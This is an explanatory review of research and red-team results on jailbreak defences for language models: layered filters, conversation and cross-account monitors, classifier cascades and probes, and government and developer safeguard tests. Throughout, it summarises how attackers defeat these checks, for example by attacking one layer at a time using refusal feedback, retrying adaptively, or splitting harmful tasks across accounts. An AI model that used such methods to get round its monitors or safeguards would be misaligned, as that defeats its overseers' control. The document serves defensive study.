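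| Defence | Qwen, fixed prompt | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, fixed prompt | Llama, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The layered defence did best in every column, but on Qwen a persistent attacker still beat it on 45% of requests. The attacker's first attempts succeeded about as often as the fixed prompts, so the increase came from later attempts. If ten attempts each had an independent 9.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed 64% of the time. The measured rate is lower, probably because some requests stay difficult however often the attacker rewords them.

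On Llama, the same defence held the attacker to a success rate of 11.7%. The model reviews its own answers, so the defence is limited by how well the model recognises harm in them. Llama also did well with the self-reminder alone, at 16.3%, and the difference could be due to chance. On the fixed prompts, the self-reminder and spotlighting looked equally good for Llama, but when the attacker had ten attempts, spotlighting failed about twice as often. The fixed prompts alone would therefore have misled a developer choosing a single defence for Llama.

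Bayoumi and colleagues kept the answers that the review suppressed, so they could work out what would have happened without it. With fixed prompts on Qwen, 20.3% of attacks got past spotlighting alone. Adding a reminder, which is the same kind of defence, lowered this by two percentage points to 18.3%, and adding the review, which checks the answer, lowered it by almost nine more to 9.7%. On Llama the three rates were 7.0%, 6.0% and 4.0%.

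They argue that the two input defences fail together because both depend on the model obeying an added instruction. They report that 73% of the requests that beat spotlighting on Qwen also beat the self-reminder. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the self-reminder failed on 60% of all requests. If the defences had failed independently, about 60% of the requests that beat spotlighting would still have beaten the self-reminder.

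The layers roughly doubled false refusals on Qwen, from 9.6% to 19.6%, and more than tripled them on Llama, from 8.0% to 25.6%. These figures come from the borderline prompts in XSTest, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. The review caused only 16 of the 49 false refusals on Qwen and four of the 64 on Llama. A developer might therefore get much of the protection with fewer false refusals by keeping the review and weakening the input defences, but Bayoumi and colleagues didn't test that combination.

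Bayoumi and colleagues tested whether the attacker needed to read the replies. On 100 of the requests to Qwen, they told the attacker only that each attempt had failed. Without the replies, it beat the layered defence on 41 requests instead of 48, and the undefended model on 70 instead of 72. Neither difference is statistically significant. Most of the attacker's advantage came from having more tries, so they doubt that vaguer refusals would help much. But neither version of the test revealed which layer had stopped an attempt, and that information could be more useful to the attacker than the text of a refusal.

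The earlier design, whose risk gate left 116 of the 300 requests unprotected, also did worse than spotlighting alone, applied to every request. With fixed prompts, 26.3% of attacks succeeded against the earlier design on Qwen and 14.7% on Llama, compared with 20.3% and 7.0% against spotlighting alone. The earlier design also used spotlighting, along with a step that paraphrased the request, but applied them only to requests that the gate had flagged.

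An automated attacker can easily make more than ten attempts. In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) allowed thousands. They compared an ordinary classifier, which judges each query separately, with a system that also keeps track of earlier queries. The second system groups queries with similar meanings across accounts. When a group reaches five queries, another language model reviews a sample of them. If it judges the group harmful, the system blocks every later query that falls into that group.

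Two automated attacks, one of them a version of PAIR, succeeded on 77% and 80% of 35 harmful requests against the ordinary classifier. Adding the memory reduced these rates to 0% and 9%. Here the backup layer detects the attacker from the repeated attempts, so it doesn't depend on the front-line classifier detecting its own failure. But the memory also blocked 3.5% of harmless queries, ten times as many as the ordinary classifier.

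Sabolić and colleagues then adapted the attacks to the memory, and success rates rose to between 97% and 100%. Other attackers in their tests tried to make the system block ordinary users, and raised its false refusal rate by about five percentage points while sending only 0.1% of the traffic. Attackers could reach the reserve from the beginning, because anyone who can send queries can influence what it stores.

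These tests counted an attack as successful if it got past the classifiers, whether or not a model would then have given a useful answer. The classifiers were general-purpose language models with written instructions, which may be easier to fool than specially trained ones. The defence also had no account-level measures. One of the attacks could use up to 250,000 queries per harmful request, which would be much harder on a service that limits or bans accounts.

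### Leading up to the request

Researchers disagree about how much a conversation helps an attacker beyond allowing extra tries. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites an experiment in which human attackers used conversations to succeed on more than 70% of HarmBench requests, against defences that stopped over 90% of single-message attacks. But *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) cites a study that found conversational jailbreaks about as effective as the same number of fresh single-message attempts.

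An average over many attack techniques can hide the effect of extra turns on some of them. *APort Vault* (2026) reports attacks on AI agents that approve payments. Extra turns raised the number of successes for one family of attacks from one in 2,184 attempts to 112 in 2,183, but made little difference for the other families.

A backup layer can look for repeated attempts if conversations mostly give attackers more tries, but it has to analyze how the turns relate if the attack depends on each turn preparing the next. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether letting the layer read the whole conversation helps.

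*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) reports a test in which a detector scored each user message in a set of recorded conversations, first by itself and then together with the user's earlier messages. Including the earlier messages reduced the share of harmless conversations it flagged from 51% to 22%, and the share of harmful ones it missed from 6.3% to 4.2%. Even the lower rate of false alarms would be too high for a public service, since it would interrupt more than a fifth of harmless conversations.

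*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* describes a detector designed for conversations from the start. One part summarises each turn, and another looks for patterns across the summaries, such as a return to a topic the model has already refused. On 14,038 test conversations, the detector caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks, and 95.9% of the conversations it flagged were jailbreaks. It produced half as many false alarms as Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the other systems tested. When the researchers replaced the second part with a simple average of the turns, the detector did significantly worse.

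The 95.9% figure depends on how common jailbreaks are. If jailbreaks made up about half of the test data, as they did in the training data, the detector wrongly flagged about 4% of harmless conversations. On a service where one conversation in a thousand is a jailbreak, that would mean more than 40 false alarms for every jailbreak caught. A service could tolerate that many false alarms if a flag only triggered a closer check, but not if it ended the conversation.

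Catching a jailbreak after the harmful answer is also too late. *SpecGuard* (2026) therefore measured when a conversation monitor raised its first alarm. The monitor caught more jailbreaks, both by the halfway point of the conversation and by the end, when it used evidence from the order of the turns. Across three test sets, it caught 25, 172 and 184 additional jailbreaks, with 1, 14 and 5 additional false alarms respectively.

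Other detectors got worse when they were given more of the conversation. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) tested Llama Guard 3 with and without the earlier turns, each time with a threshold that blocked 5% of harmless conversations. In nine of 12 comparisons, more attacks got through when the earlier turns were included. In the worst case, the attack success rate rose from 23% to 61%.

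*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* found a similar problem in a detector that examines the model's parameters. The detector calculates how the parameters would have to change to make the model more likely to agree to a request, then compares this with the change typical of harmful requests. On real conversations, it worked best when it scored each user message separately. Adding more turns made signs of harm harder to detect because it mixed them with ordinary talk.

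The detector's results also depended heavily on the choice of harmless conversations. It scored jailbreaks higher than tidy artificial conversations about cooking, travel and similar topics 98% of the time, but this fell to 76% with real conversations of similar length to the jailbreaks. A threshold chosen on the artificial conversations flagged more than 90% of the harmless real ones. On 149 successful Crescendo attacks, which escalate gradually, the detector was close to chance at best, although nobody had designed those attacks to evade it.

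Training probably explains part of the disagreement. The detector that most clearly benefited from conversation history was trained on tens of thousands of whole conversations, while the one that examines parameters was designed for single prompts. Giving a single-prompt detector a longer text doesn't train it to recognize escalation. But this pattern doesn't always hold, because Llama Guard 3 is designed to accept conversation history and still did worse with it.

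Conf-Guard adds a guarantee to an existing detector about how many attacks it will stop. It updates a score after each turn and ends the conversation if the score falls below a threshold. To set the threshold, a developer chooses a target, say 90%, and collects jailbreak conversations in which the first harmful answer is marked. With 60 of these, the method picks the least strict threshold that stops at least 55 before that answer reaches the user. Requiring 55 instead of 54, which is 90% of 60, allows for the limited sample. The threshold will then stop the next attack in time with at least 90% probability, if that attack comes from the same mix as the first 60.

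That condition matters because attackers invent new techniques. When Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem tested the method on strategies missing from the sample, it met its target in most cases but not all. The guarantee also doesn't limit false refusals, since a system that ended every conversation immediately would satisfy it.

The best versions did fairly well against automated attackers, letting through between 3% and 13% of attacks while stopping 5% of harmless conversations. Attacks based on prompts from human red-teamers were harder to stop, succeeding 20% of the time against a model with its normal safety behaviour and 47% against one instructed to comply more readily. A developer who tests a conversation monitor only with automated attacks may therefore overestimate how well it works.

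### Splitting the task into pieces

When a task is split into harmless-looking requests, the conversation history should help more, because each message contains less evidence. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested this on AI agents in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, using 582 harmful tasks, each split into three to 13 requests within one conversation, and 583 harmless ones.

A monitor that read only the agent's current message caught 78% of the harmful conversations, while one that read everything so far caught 96%. Both monitors used thresholds that allowed false alarms on up to 10% of harmless conversations, which is far too many for a large service.

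Pramod and colleagues also tested whether the alarm came at the right time, which they defined as between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the step that completed the task. The monitor with the full history got the timing right only 17% of the time, compared with 33% for the one that read a single message and 50% for the best design they tried. Almost all the mistimed alarms were early.

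An early alarm is much more useful to a defender than a late one because it still prevents the harm. But early alarms often came during preparatory steps that weren't harmful in themselves and that a legitimate user might also take. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions also raised an alarm in 28% to 48% of the conversations where the agent refused at the first harmful step. Many of these backup layers would therefore use resources on attacks that the model had already stopped.

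All the pieces in this experiment were in one conversation. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, concludes that a defence must link separate conversations to reliably detect pieces spread across them. Account-level monitoring, such as the defence in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), can link them only if the user keeps the same account.

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid that assumption. They built an attack that spread hacking tasks over many accounts, and a standard monitor caught it only about a fifth as often as earlier attacks. Their own monitor groups similar activity from different accounts and sends suspicious groups to a language model, which reads them together. Sabolić and colleagues later borrowed this design for their tests on repeated attempts.

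The improvement was modest. When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones by 100 to one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks and flagged 1.47% of harmless conversations. At the same rate of false alarms, the best standard monitor caught 55%. So a monitor reading one transcript at a time could also have caught most of the attacks that the new monitor caught. When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones by only ten to one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks. Real services have much more harmless traffic than either test.

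Brown and colleagues counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked any harmful request in it. A blocked attacker may be able to get the missing piece some other way, so these figures don't measure how many attacks failed altogether. The new monitor usually caught attacks after fewer harmful steps than the standard one, so linking accounts can save time. To catch 85% of attacks, the new monitor had to flag 4.3% of harmless conversations, compared with 9.0% for the standard one.

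Six red-teamers then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its scores and groupings. In more than 100,000 attempts, they found ways to delay detection, which Brown and colleagues tried to fix. Unexpectedly, the monitor caught ordinary jailbreaks as well as split tasks, because attackers reused similar wordings under different accounts. It became more likely to flag a request as related activity built up in other sessions, but a longer history within the same conversation helped only up to a point.

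Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, assumed that the defender has no account information. The pieces of a harmful task may have little in common on the surface. For example, a question about old wiring and a question about insurance might both be useful to someone planning to burn down a house. TwinGate therefore learns from thousands of split-up tasks which pieces tend to serve the same purpose, and blocks a request that fits with an earlier one.

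TwinGate blocked at least one piece of 77% of the harmful tasks while wrongly blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. A monitor that read a fixed window of recent requests caught a similar share, but its false alarm rate exceeded 10%. TwinGate can't catch the first piece of a task because it has nothing yet to compare it with. On average, its first block came at about the third piece, so the attacker already had one or two answers. Attackers who adapted to TwinGate still succeeded on 18% of tasks.

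Four months later, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. (Bowen Sun is the first author of both papers.) Suppose that three new accounts each ask for a different piece of a harmful task. They may belong to one attacker who will combine the answers, or to three strangers with ordinary reasons for asking. If the service sees the same traffic in both cases, any rule based on that traffic has to make the same decisions in both, so it either refuses the strangers or helps the attacker.

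The rule can do better if harmless users behave differently from attackers. For example, if the people who normally ask for these pieces have long-standing accounts, three requests from new accounts are suspicious. Sun, Zhao and colleagues prove that such differences can give useful protection against an attacker who follows a fixed plan and never retries. But an attacker who can retry learns which requests and identities get through. With enough retries, the attack succeeds almost every time, even against the best possible rule, unless the rule also blocks many harmless requests.

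They tested this with 91 tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces the tasks needed. A defence was allowed to block at most 1% of these harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. They tried ten defences, including one that knew exactly which piece each request would supply, and adapted both TwinGate and Brown and colleagues' design to the test. Every defence either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many harmless requests. On kinds of task that were new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and all of them by the second.

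The two results are compatible because the tests used different harmless requests. TwinGate mostly had to separate pieces of harmful tasks from general traffic. In the later test, it also had to separate them from harmless requests for the same information. Such requests may be common in programming, where thousands of people need the same small function, and rarer for specialised laboratory methods. To know which result applies, a developer would have to measure how many ordinary users ask for the pieces of a dangerous task.

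Better classification can't solve the problem when an attacker's traffic looks the same as ordinary users' traffic, so Sun, Zhao and colleagues recommend changing what the defender knows or controls. A service could link identities more reliably, make new identities harder to obtain, or control how people use the answers.

### Defeating the layers one at a time

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built layered safeguards and tested them with requests for catastrophic misuse. Ordinary attacks succeeded on 0% of the requests, while an attack aimed at each layer in turn succeeded on 71%, or 33% when the attacker had no access to the target.

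The 71% success rate depended on the attacker knowing which layer had blocked each failed attempt. In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025), an earlier summary of the work, McKenzie and colleagues therefore advise developers to make every refusal look the same and take the same time. A filter on the answer can't respond until the model has written something, so a quick refusal can reveal that the filter on the request blocked the attempt. If quick refusals are delayed to match slow ones, however, users whose harmless requests are refused also wait longer to find out. Identical messages also prevent these users from learning which safeguard made the mistake.

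Hiding the source of a refusal isn't enough by itself, given the attack's 33% success rate. McKenzie and colleagues also advise developers not to use publicly available models as their filters, since an attacker can practise on a public model without the developer noticing. Many of the stacks that researchers have tested use such models, including Llama Guard and WildGuard. A filter that performs well in a published comparison may therefore be less secure in use, because anyone can download it.

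They also recommend testing layered safeguards with attacks designed for several layers. A developer who had tested only the ordinary attacks would have reported an attack success rate of 0%.

McKenzie and colleagues favoured the defender by letting the filters wrongly flag up to 15% of harmless requests, far more than a commercial service could accept. Other conditions helped the attacker, as the models were probably much smaller than those in commercial systems and the filters lacked the extensive specialised training that Anthropic gives its classifiers.

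## Red-team tests of safeguards built for production

Anthropic has offered outside red-teamers, who have permission to attack a system and report its weaknesses, up to $35,000 for getting past its classifiers. They attacked four successive designs, trying to obtain help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The UK government's AI Security Institute also tests safeguards, and developers publish their own results. These tests resemble attacks on a commercial service more closely than the small-model experiments do. They measure what the safeguards block, but not what an attacker would lose by being banned.

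### Two classifiers, then one that reads the exchange

Anthropic published the first Constitutional Classifiers in 2025. They are named after a "constitution", a set of written rules about what content to allow or block, which Anthropic uses to generate artificial training examples. One classifier checked the request and another checked the answer. Cunningham and colleagues, who later redesigned the system, reported that it required 23% more computation and refused 0.38% of queries in real traffic. The extra computation and the refusals both limited its use on a large service.

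They then compared a version of this arrangement with three newer ones. Each red-teamer received eight questions about the weapons and looked for a single technique that would get detailed answers to all of them. To mark the answers, Anthropic had a model without safeguards answer the same questions, and language models turned its answers into marking schemes. An answer counted as harmful if it earned at least half as many marks as the unprotected model's. A technique that drew harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

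Red-teamers sent 695,000 queries to the older pair of classifiers and found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities. Four of the 13 techniques worked on all eight questions. The red-teamers estimated that those four took an average of 27 hours each to find.

The exchange classifier, which reads the answer alongside the request, replaced both of the older classifiers. Red-teamers found two high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, less than half as many per query as they had found with the older pair. One vulnerability worked on all eight questions and took 100 hours to find. The single classifier therefore did at least as well as two that each specialised in either requests or answers, so the number of layers is a poor measure of a system's strength. The new classifier cost 50% more to run because a larger model now read the answers.

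### Two cascades

To cut that cost, Anthropic put a smaller exchange classifier in front of the large one. The small classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the large one, which decided what to block. The large classifier can't catch attacks that the small one misses, so Anthropic made the small one strict enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in its internal collections.

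The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Part of the saving came from an updated version of the large classifier, which by itself used three times less compute. The small classifier accounted for about 77% of the cascade's compute because it had to read every exchange.

Red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in this cascade in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as for the single exchange classifier. Finding one took 33 hours on average. No technique submitted to the bounty programme worked on all eight questions, but that result depended on who took part and how much time they chose to spend. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for this design, with substantial effort and automated tools.

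In the January 2026 design, a probe takes over the first stage. It scores each token that the protected model reads or writes by multiplying the model's activations by learned weights and adding up the results. One odd token could produce a misleadingly high score, so Anthropic averages the scores over 16 tokens at a time during training and uses a running average in live use.

Such a probe is hard to train because each example has one label for the whole exchange, and a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. Ordinary training would push the probe to score those harmless openings as harmful. Anthropic instead gives the most weight to the tokens that the probe rates most likely to be harmful, so the probe can score an opening as harmless without penalty, even if the exchange turns harmful later.

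When the probe's score passes a threshold, a text classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose positive scores indicate harm and the system blocks any exchange with a final score above zero. If the probe gives an exchange 2 and the classifier gives it −1, the final score is 0.65 and the system blocks it, although the classifier alone would have let it through. If the classifier gives it −3 instead, the final score is −0.25 and the exchange passes. The second classifier could clear an exchange by itself in the earlier cascade, but here it has to outweigh the probe.

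Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts on this system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to develop and didn't work on all eight questions. Anthropic also ran the system in the background on a month of real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Some of those may have been genuine attacks, so the rate of false refusals could be lower.

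| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in a cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, joined by a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

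### How far the counts can be trusted

The drop of more than 96% in computing cost, shown in the second-to-last column, is the most reliable result in the table because Anthropic can measure that cost precisely. The vulnerability rates are less reliable because they are based on 21 discoveries in total.

If the older pair and the exchange classifier were equally strong, a split at least as favourable to the exchange classifier as 13 to two would happen about one time in four, given the number of queries each received. If the two cascades were equally strong, a split like five to one would happen about half the time. The red-team results therefore give almost no reason to think that the probe made the system harder to break, but they suggest that it made the system much cheaper to run without an obvious loss of strength.

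Together, the three designs that read whole exchanges had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older pair. A gap that large would occur by chance only about one time in 20. This is moderately good evidence for letting a classifier see both the request and the answer, but there is very little evidence for ranking the three designs that do so.

Before testing the cascades, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the rewards for techniques that worked on all eight, and gave red-teamers the old questions and marking schemes to practise with. Most of these changes helped the attackers, so the later designs may be somewhat stronger than they appear from their results. The designs also protected different Claude models, but Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, at least for the first two designs, because earlier work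 had found that the whole system's robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

The rate of discoveries per query also doesn't measure how much effort each discovery took. The 198,000 attempts on the final system average nearly two a minute, so some red-teamers presumably used scripts. More automation means more queries per discovery, which makes the system look safer even if each discovery takes no more effort.

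Anthropic found during development and red-teaming that bugs in the software around the classifiers could work as jailbreaks. If a configuration error stops text from reaching the classifiers, neither more classifiers nor more accurate ones would help. This is one reason Cunningham and colleagues recommend testing the complete system from end to end.

The way they counted queries is also relevant to account-level monitoring. They included only users whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, a crude rule for spotting attackers, since anyone else might have been using the free access for ordinary work. If the final system refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic, an account at 5% is refused at a hundred times the usual rate. A commercial service could investigate such an account long before it had made 198,000 attempts, although a biologist with legitimate questions might also exceed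 5%, and an attacker could spread the attempts over many accounts.

### Why a probe makes a good partner

Before building the final system, Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe with two text classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges. Red-teamers had produced these exchanges while trying to get harmful information, and none of the classifiers had been trained on those red-teamers' work. Each classifier's threshold was set so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations.

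The best probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks, fewer than the smaller text classifier and almost as few as the larger one, though it adds almost no computation. However, it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

Pairing the probe with the larger text classifier reduced the attack success rate well below that of either alone. Pairing the two text classifiers helped only slightly, probably because they ranked the attempts by suspiciousness in a similar order, while the ranking from the probe, which doesn't read the words, differed more. Littlewood and Strigini's advice to force parts of a system to use different methods seems to work here.

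Cunningham and colleagues describe this as more independent errors, but they measured the correlation between scores. Two classifiers could rank thousands of attempts differently and still miss the same dozen. The improvement from pairing is better evidence because it is based on the attacks that got through. It is slightly inflated, since they tuned the weights within each pair on the same exchanges they used to measure the result, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the larger classifier.

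These results seem to conflict with Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment on Vicuna, where a probe caught 89 of 100 plainly worded requests but none of them after an automated search had reworded them to evade it. The main difference is that nobody wrote the 7,000 recorded exchanges to get past Anthropic's probe, so the 1.4% success rate of those old attacks shows little about how well new ones would do.

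The probes also differed in that the ones on Vicuna read activations from early or halfway through the model's computation, while Anthropic's reads them from every stage. When Cunningham and colleagues restricted their probe to fewer stages, it consistently did worse.

The bounty programme is a better test of the probe than the recorded exchanges, because red-teamers could adapt to the live system. An attacker who kept the probe's score below the threshold would never have faced the second classifier. If the probe had been as easy to fool as the probes on Vicuna, the red-teamers should have found more than one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. But they were people working through an ordinary interface, and an automated search aimed at the probe might do better.

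### Tests by the AI Security Institute

The UK government set up the AI Security Institute in November 2023 to test advanced AI systems. In December 2025, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* summarised two years of results and reported that the institute's testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined.

The Institute also found that jailbreaks were getting harder to find in some areas. It compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for the newer system, whose extra safeguards delayed the first success. Once found, the jailbreaks worked about equally well on both systems.

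The 40-fold rise comes from one pair of systems in one of the most heavily defended subjects. The Institute warns that safeguards vary greatly between developers and kinds of request, and depend on whether the model's weights are public. The Institute measured whether the models complied, and a model can comply but give an answer that is wrong or that a beginner couldn't use.

This finding is consistent with Anthropic's bounty results. No participant in Anthropic's last two rounds found a technique that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the programme beat one of those two designs. The Institute's testers are also experts, and a developer who wants to know whether a universal jailbreak exists learns more from a few experts than from many casual attempts.

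In February 2026 the Institute reported an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks against production classifiers. It advised developers to monitor for patterns across many requests as well as judging each one separately. The accounts in its tests were exempt from bans, so the tests didn't measure how far the attack would have got on a service that closed accounts after repeated refusals.

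The Institute's results on a later OpenAI model were less encouraging than the 40-fold rise. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's published account of the model's capabilities, risks and safeguards, describes several rounds in which the Institute attacked the safeguards and OpenAI repaired them. In every round, the Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing exploits for them, without appearing to make it less capable. OpenAI worked to fix the particular jailbreaks before release, but the Institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

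Unlike ordinary attackers, the testers could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. This feedback lets an attacker work on one layer at a time. An outsider would probably need much longer than a few hours, though nobody has measured how much longer. The weaknesses exist whether or not an attacker can see the labels.

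### OpenAI's safeguards with blocking on and off

Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching for universal jailbreaks. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of steps, so the jailbreak had to keep working throughout each task.

| Condition | CyberGym tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.0% |
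| Jailbreak, blocking switched on | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, after further repairs | 0% |

The blocking safeguards stopped the attacker from completing nearly nine-tenths of the tasks that the jailbreak would otherwise have allowed. The jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability, unlike the disguises that made Claude Opus 4 much worse at science questions, so a defender can't count on a successful jailbreak to produce poor answers.

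The final 0% applies to an attack that OpenAI had already studied and repaired against. The Institute's testers were still finding new ones.

OpenAI also tested its two-stage monitor on a deliberately difficult set of conversations. The monitor caught 94.8% of the high-risk ones about biology, but only 80.6% of those about cybersecurity. OpenAI gives separate figures for prompts and for the model's responses:

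| Subject | Caught from the prompt | Caught from the response | Caught overall | Expected overall if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

The expected figures come from multiplying the miss rates for prompts and responses. If the overall figure counts everything that either check caught, the checks' misses have a correlation of about 0.4 for biology and 0.8 for cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, checking the prompt as well as the response raised the overall figure by less than one percentage point. This may be partly because the same kind of monitor makes both judgements, and partly because professional security work and criminal hacking can look alike in both prompts and responses.

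### Strengthening the model behind the filters

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI had concentrated on the classifiers and monitors around the model. In its account of preparing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI explains that it then invested more in the model's own refusals. The change was large. The table shows how often each model, without any of the other safeguards, refused a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, according to OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra:

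| Subject of the jailbreak prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The comparison is unfair to GPT-5.6 Sol, because automated attackers wrote the prompts to beat earlier OpenAI models. To check that GPT-6 Astra hadn't just learned to recognise familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that wasn't used to train it. OpenAI also ran attackers that change their approach during a multi-turn conversation, and a model passed only if it withstood every attempt. GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

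Still, a layered system can rely much more on some layers than on others. On the biological prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol's trained refusals would have stopped about one attack in 17 at the high-risk level and one in ten at the severe level, leaving the classifiers and monitors to stop the rest. A diagram of the safeguards would not have shown how little the refusals contributed.

Refusal rates for the model alone don't show how much would also get past the monitors, because the model and the monitors may miss the same prompts. OpenAI also attacked the complete system. Jailbreaks that had worked on earlier models no longer produced working exploits on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can exploit known flaws in a browser component. New searches found other jailbreaks that got it to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added safeguards against them. One part of this effort used about 200,000 hours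 of computing.

Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the system and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to obtain help that the policies forbid and leave the model able to do the task well. The testers could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt, so their failure is more reassuring than if they had received only identical refusals. But OpenAI's own searches had found jailbreaks, which suggests that the outside testers failed because of limited time as well as strong safeguards.

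SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran its own set of requests on both models with safeguards on. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from about 1%.

A layer that is strong in one version can also weaken in the next. Pre-release versions of an earlier model had refused requests about evading screening even without the classifiers, but the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused them. SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026 and reported its preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

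### Wider margins for more capable models

Both companies have responded to more capable models by blocking more. OpenAI estimated that the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on previous models. It expected this to interfere with some harmless work, and it let users of ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

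Anthropic made a similar choice for Claude Fable 5.1. Because the model was better at cybersecurity tasks than its predecessor, Anthropic set a wider safety margin and accepted that the classifiers would still block some harmless or borderline requests. It had reduced false refusals since the launch of Fable 5, but the safeguards were still more likely to intervene than those on Opus 5, another of its models. Anthropic had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, its term for the most serious kind. This is a narrower claim than having found no jailbreaks at all, and a more credible one given the Institute's experience with every system it tested.

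## What happened to safeguards in public use

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later, after researchers at Amazon got past its safeguards and the US government intervened. The model was back on sale by 1 July with a new classifier, so outsiders could see the front line fail and Anthropic repair it. Bans and monitoring are much harder to observe. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from AI companies' reports or from files that attackers accidentally left exposed online.

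### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems. Anthropic considered the model better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on the safeguards in the month before it offered a version to everyone.

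When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers it instead. A programmer whose harmless question is blocked therefore gets a somewhat weaker answer rather than none, so Anthropic can set a stricter threshold without annoying its customers as much. An attacker gets whatever help Opus 4.8 would give and faces no penalty for triggering the switch.

The Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Although Amazon is Anthropic's largest outside investor, the researchers took their report to the US Commerce Department rather than to Anthropic, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026). On 12 June the department issued the export-control order that led Anthropic to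 shut down both models for everyone.

Anthropic then trained a classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic said the classifier blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time, and that the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker would need. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June.

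Like OpenAI's final 0% on GPT-5.6, the 99% applies only to an attack that the developer had already studied.

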